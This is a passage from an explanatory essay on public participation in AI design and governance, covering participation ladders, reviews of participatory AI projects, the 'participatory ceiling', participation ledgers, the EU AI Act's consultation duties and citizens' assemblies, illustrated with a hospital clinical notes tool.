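Suppose OpenAI invited the daughter back, and she found that the new model says so when it can't identify which tablet is causing the dizziness. She would have got what she asked for, but she would have had no power to stop the company from doing the opposite.

### Four modes of participation

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder of citizen participation" for public planning. It has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, with consultation and partnership in between. Arnstein objected to the lower rungs because they let officials invite people to take part without giving up any power.

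Delgado and colleagues drew on the ladder and several later schemes to describe four modes of participation. The table applies them to the clinical notes tool.

| Mode | What participants do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | State their preferences | Patients rank three consent forms that the company has drafted |
| Inclusion | Discuss options that others have defined | Patients and doctors debate which of the tool's privacy settings to use |
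| Collaboration | Help to create the options | Patients help design a way to keep a remark out of the notes |
| Ownership | Decide both the outcome and how to reach it | A patients' council runs the process and can reject the tool |

A single project can involve several modes of participation. A hospital might buy a tool without asking patients, then collaborate with them on the consent screen. Delgado and colleagues therefore look separately at why a project involves people, what they can change, who takes part and how.

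Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. Many patients would like a correct record but don't want to sit on a council. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that if participants had to make every decision, "they don't have a life to live". They call this argument a straw man that helps to justify weaker forms of participation. A patients' council could decide whether to buy the tool and leave details such as button colours to the company.

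### What participants have been allowed to decide

Delgado and colleagues also reviewed 80 research papers, published by 2023, that reported using participatory methods to design AI systems.

| What happened in the project | Papers (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or objective | 8 |
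| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |

Most projects only consulted people, usually just once. The review covered AI projects, so it might have missed communities that rejected AI at the start, which makes the zero less informative than it looks. But these projects all set out to be participatory, so ordinary AI projects probably shared even fewer decisions. Many of the systems, such as robots and recommendation systems, were much narrower than a general-purpose model.

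Twelve researchers who wrote the papers told Delgado and colleagues why they had scaled back their plans. They lacked time and money, and managers' targets or legal rules limited what they could offer participants. One described talking "to a bunch of people" and calling it "human-centered design".

Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023), in *Going public*, looked inside commercial AI companies. Between September 2022 and January 2023 they interviewed nine people who worked at such companies and three outside experts. Most of the interviewees thought public participation was a good thing, but they described several obstacles:

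- It is expensive, and few employees have the training to work with community groups.
- Nobody clearly has responsibility for it, and employees who do it get little recognition.
- Companies have little reason to publish what they learn, which might help competitors or attract criticism.
- Staff worry about exploiting participants, especially those from marginalised groups.
- People find it hard to comment on a technology that has no clear use.

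One interviewee recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Another obstacle was that public pressure seemed to have little financial effect. The same interviewee said five years of critical headlines had not affected their company's share price or revenue.

Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations, and many of those who accepted already had an interest in the subject. Even so, most could list methods they had heard of but say little about what their own companies had done. This suggests such work was rare, though some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential projects. The interviews also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI ran their public consultations on rules.

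*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a public atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. The atlas covers the stages at which people took part, and a project can count at several stages.

| Stage | Projects (of 131) |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 85 |
| Governance | 72 |
| Evaluation | 57 |
| Collecting data | 37 |
| Deployment | 33 |
| Design | 24 |
| Training the model | 16 |
| Developing the model | 9 |

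People took part in defining the problem in nearly two-thirds of these projects, whereas participants could shape a system's purpose in only a tenth of the papers Delgado and colleagues reviewed. This difference doesn't mean practice has improved since 2023, because the atlas includes a project only if public documents describe a way for participants to influence decisions. That rule excludes most of the weak consultations that were common in the earlier review. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

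The atlas is partly meant to remedy this. A hospital planning a patients' council could use it to see how others have set one up. Anyone can dispute an entry or attach a note to it, and notes stay separate from corrections so that a later edit can't erase a criticism. But the atlas depends on what organisations choose to publish, and it does not rate how well they treated participants.

### Is there a participatory ceiling?

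Suresh and colleagues argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant for almost every purpose, a limit they call the participatory ceiling. They reviewed the main ways outsiders contribute to such models and found that most involve only consultation or inclusion. Raters who compare answers are only consulted. In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave and may discuss their findings with its developers, but the developers decide what to fix.

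Part of the argument is that companies have little incentive to work with communities. They exist mainly to serve their shareholders, and they have even less reason to involve communities when they aren't legally liable for harm caused by products built on their models. A community advisory board could also criticise the company publicly or attract regulators' attention. The interviews by Groves and colleagues support this, but incentives can change. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Companies will evidently accept some scrutiny, but evaluators inspect a model without deciding what it should do, and they don't represent the people it affects.

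Public ownership would not necessarily give patients or teachers much control, although it would remove the shareholders and voters could punish a government that ignored them. Suresh and colleagues think any central developer, including a government or university, would keep its power because everyone who wanted to change the model would have to go through it. Delgado and colleagues' public-sector interviewees also had trouble sharing decisions. One pointed out that children affected by a system had no say because the law did not consider them capable of deciding. A state-owned developer would also answer to its own country's voters, while people elsewhere might use the model just as much.

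Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would let other organisations adapt it, but Suresh and colleagues argue that few of them could afford to run a very large model. Releasing the weights would therefore help a national health service more than a village clinic.

The other part of the argument is that people can say more about a specific use of a model than about models in general. Suresh and colleagues imagine a high-school teacher being asked whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. She could say much more about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in her own classroom. Similarly, an interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study described a public discussion of AI's general benefits and harms that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact, while people on product teams got much clearer feedback.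 The number of users also matters. The patients of one hospital might fill a meeting room, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and every group among them would have to compete for a single company's attention.

The consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI count against the strongest version of this argument. The public's rules changed how Anthropic's research model behaved, and OpenAI amended its Model Spec. Suresh and colleagues accept that such projects include people in discussion, but object that participants have little say over whether a company builds a model, what data it uses or where it is deployed. Both companies also kept the final decision on the rules.

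Some questions, though, affect everyone. No single school or hospital should decide whether a model may tailor political messages to individual voters, for example, and citizens already help to settle such questions through elections and referendums. Other questions depend on local knowledge, such as which accents the notes tool keeps getting wrong, and a national vote would be a poor way to answer them. The argument from context is convincing for these local questions, but much less so for general rules.

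Large projects can also be participatory. Elmqvist and colleagues cite one that built translation systems for over 30 African languages with contributors who had no formal training. However, those contributors shared a clear task, unlike users of a general-purpose model.

### Three layers

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where people use a model. They divide the work into three layers. The foundation is the general model. The domain layer above it, or "subfloor", is where organisations in one field share data, standards and tests. The application layer, or "surface", is a particular tool in a particular place.

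One of their examples, a system that transcribes and summarises consultations, is very similar to the clinical notes tool. It has to handle many accents and dialects without introducing medical errors or stereotypes. The developer of the general model knows too little about local patients to manage this alone. A single clinic may have too few recordings of a less common dialect, and hundreds of clinics would waste effort if each ran the same tests.

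In the domain layer, patient organisations would therefore pool their data and knowledge. An organisation in a mostly Black community might collect recordings of African American speech and ask Black midwives which errors in maternity care to look for. Another might record the accents and idioms of an Asian American immigrant community and test how the system handles mental health. Together they could train a shared speech recognition model and check it regularly for both sets of problems.

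A hospital would start from this shared model and its test results. The hospital's patients and staff would then decide whether they wanted the tool at all. If they did, they could add local checks and a way for a patient to refuse recording. The woman who wanted her drinking left out of the notes could raise the issue before the hospital decided how the tool should work.

The domain layer could also put pressure on the developer. In another example, news organisations and a media union jointly license their articles and demand payment from companies that train models on them. A large part of the industry would be harder to ignore than one journalist, who has little bargaining power.

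These examples are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with an expert in the field. They also admit several weaknesses. A domain body that covered too much, such as the whole English language, could become as remote as the developer. If the notes tool recorded a wrong dose, the developer, the patient organisations and the hospital could each blame the others. The work could also fall on people who already have little time or power. A hospital's patients could reject the tool but still couldn't correct a fault in the general model, so the proposal mostly works around the ceiling instead of raising it.

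### Tracing a contribution to a change

Even a hospital that listens to its patients may forget what they said when the company updates the tool. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), Mushkani proposes a participation ledger, a record that computers can read and auditors can check. With the notes tool, it might work like this:

1. A patient reports that the tool recorded a remark she had asked the doctor to leave out. The ledger stores her report with the uses she has agreed to and any payment due to her.
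2. The company changes the tool and links the change to her report.
3. It writes a test, perhaps ten invented consultations in which a patient makes the same request, and runs it on the old and new versions.
4. It repeats the test whenever it updates the tool.
5. If a later version fails, a patients' representative can issue a "capability voucher", which asks the hospital to switch off the feature until the company fixes it.
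6. If the test catches a fault, the patient earns a "participation credit", which the hospital can convert into money.

Mushkani examined the public documents of four urban AI projects and found that only one project clearly stated how it paid participants. None fully explained what participants had consented to or which changes their contributions had led to. The projects may have done more than they wrote down, but an outsider could not have checked.

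Mushkani has tested the ledger's format on sample entries but reports no long-term use. The links show only what a company says it changed and why. The hospital has to agree in advance to honour the vouchers, and even then it can pause only its own tool, not the underlying model. A record that links a patient to a remark about drinking is sensitive in itself, and credits might encourage people to submit worthless tests. The record-keeping might be too much work for a small clinic.

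### What European law requires

Legislators could require organisations to consult people, but the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mostly does not. Article 27 requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It applies only to certain high-risk uses, and drafting clinical notes is not obviously one of them. The duty was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

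Under the EU AI Act, a deployer has to identify the groups likely to be affected, describe the possible harms and explain how people can complain. It does not have to speak to those groups, though the Act's preamble says deployers could involve their representatives where appropriate. Under Article 26, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but do not have to consult them. National labour law can give workers more say.

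Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model, help companies that build on it understand it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. None of these duties requires them to consult the public. The Act does encourage stakeholder participation in design, through voluntary codes of conduct.

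Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulation to do more. Two suggested learning from the American approval process for medical devices, which they said requires companies to involve patients. Another expected companies to look for ways around any new rule.

### Citizens' assemblies

Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that executives and officials currently make most of the large decisions about AI, often in private. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up and will fund a body to coordinate safety tests and incident reports, modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. Austin objects that a government agency oversees the brokers' organisation, but nobody would oversee the new one. In a poll that Austin cites, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, though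 that does not necessarily mean they wanted to write the standards themselves.

A citizens' assembly would give some of them that chance. Organisers choose members by lot, give them time to hear evidence and discuss it, and ask them for recommendations. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed governing AI this way in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. Proposals differ greatly in how much power they would give an assembly. One option in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) is for regional panels to contribute to scientific reports and international summits, which is a form of inclusion. An article from Democracy Without Borders goes much further and suggests that a global assembly should replace or join OpenAI's appointed board members.

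Landemore and Tang want a global assembly to help set the pace of AI development. They compare the race between companies, and between the United States and China, to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each company, racing is worth 3 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too, because 75% of 4 is 3. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments need reliable checks and a witness they all trust. They doubt that evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could fill that role.

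Their argument assumes that companies would rather slow down together than race ahead of a rival that had slowed down. If racing ahead of that rival were worth 5, a company would do better by racing whatever its rival did, and trust would not help. An assembly might then have to persuade governments to impose a slowdown. Its members would also need expert evaluators to check whether a company had slowed down.

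Cost is a more serious objection for a hospital than for a large AI company. Paying 1,000 people for 40 hours at $20 an hour, the rate in the Be My AI diary study, would cost $800,000, plus travel, interpreters and staff. OpenAI could easily afford this, but most hospitals could not. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could extend deliberation beyond the usual tens or hundreds of people. This might lower the cost per person, but in Parisi and colleagues' experiment, AI facilitators changed how groups divided their money.

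Assemblies are slow, too. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a co-author of the 2023 proposal concedes that there may not be time for the full process of national meetings and a global assembly. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* points out that emergencies often need a quick response. If a model began to leak patients' records, for example, the response should not wait for 1,000 people to meet. But an assembly could decide beforehand who may switch a model off, for how long and on what grounds.

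The same essay says assemblies are poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults, partly because sharing the details could create new dangers, but it does not claim that ordinary people cannot understand the basics. Engineers are better placed to find out why a notes tool invents doses, but they have no special authority to decide how many such errors patients should accept in return for shorter waiting times.

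The hardest problem is finding a body with the authority to enforce what participants decide. DemocracyNext argues that no global public body could enforce an assembly's decisions, and would rather build up local participation. In Brussels, about 65 residents were due to meet in autumn 2026 to discuss responsible digital technology and make recommendations to the regional government (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). That government can change what its own offices buy, but it has no control over how OpenAI trains its models.

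International efforts are at an early stage. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described a global assembly that was being set up, with climate as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring public deliberation into international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September 2026. An assembly with seats on OpenAI's board would have real power over a developer, but OpenAI would have to agree to create it, or a government would have to force the company to do so.
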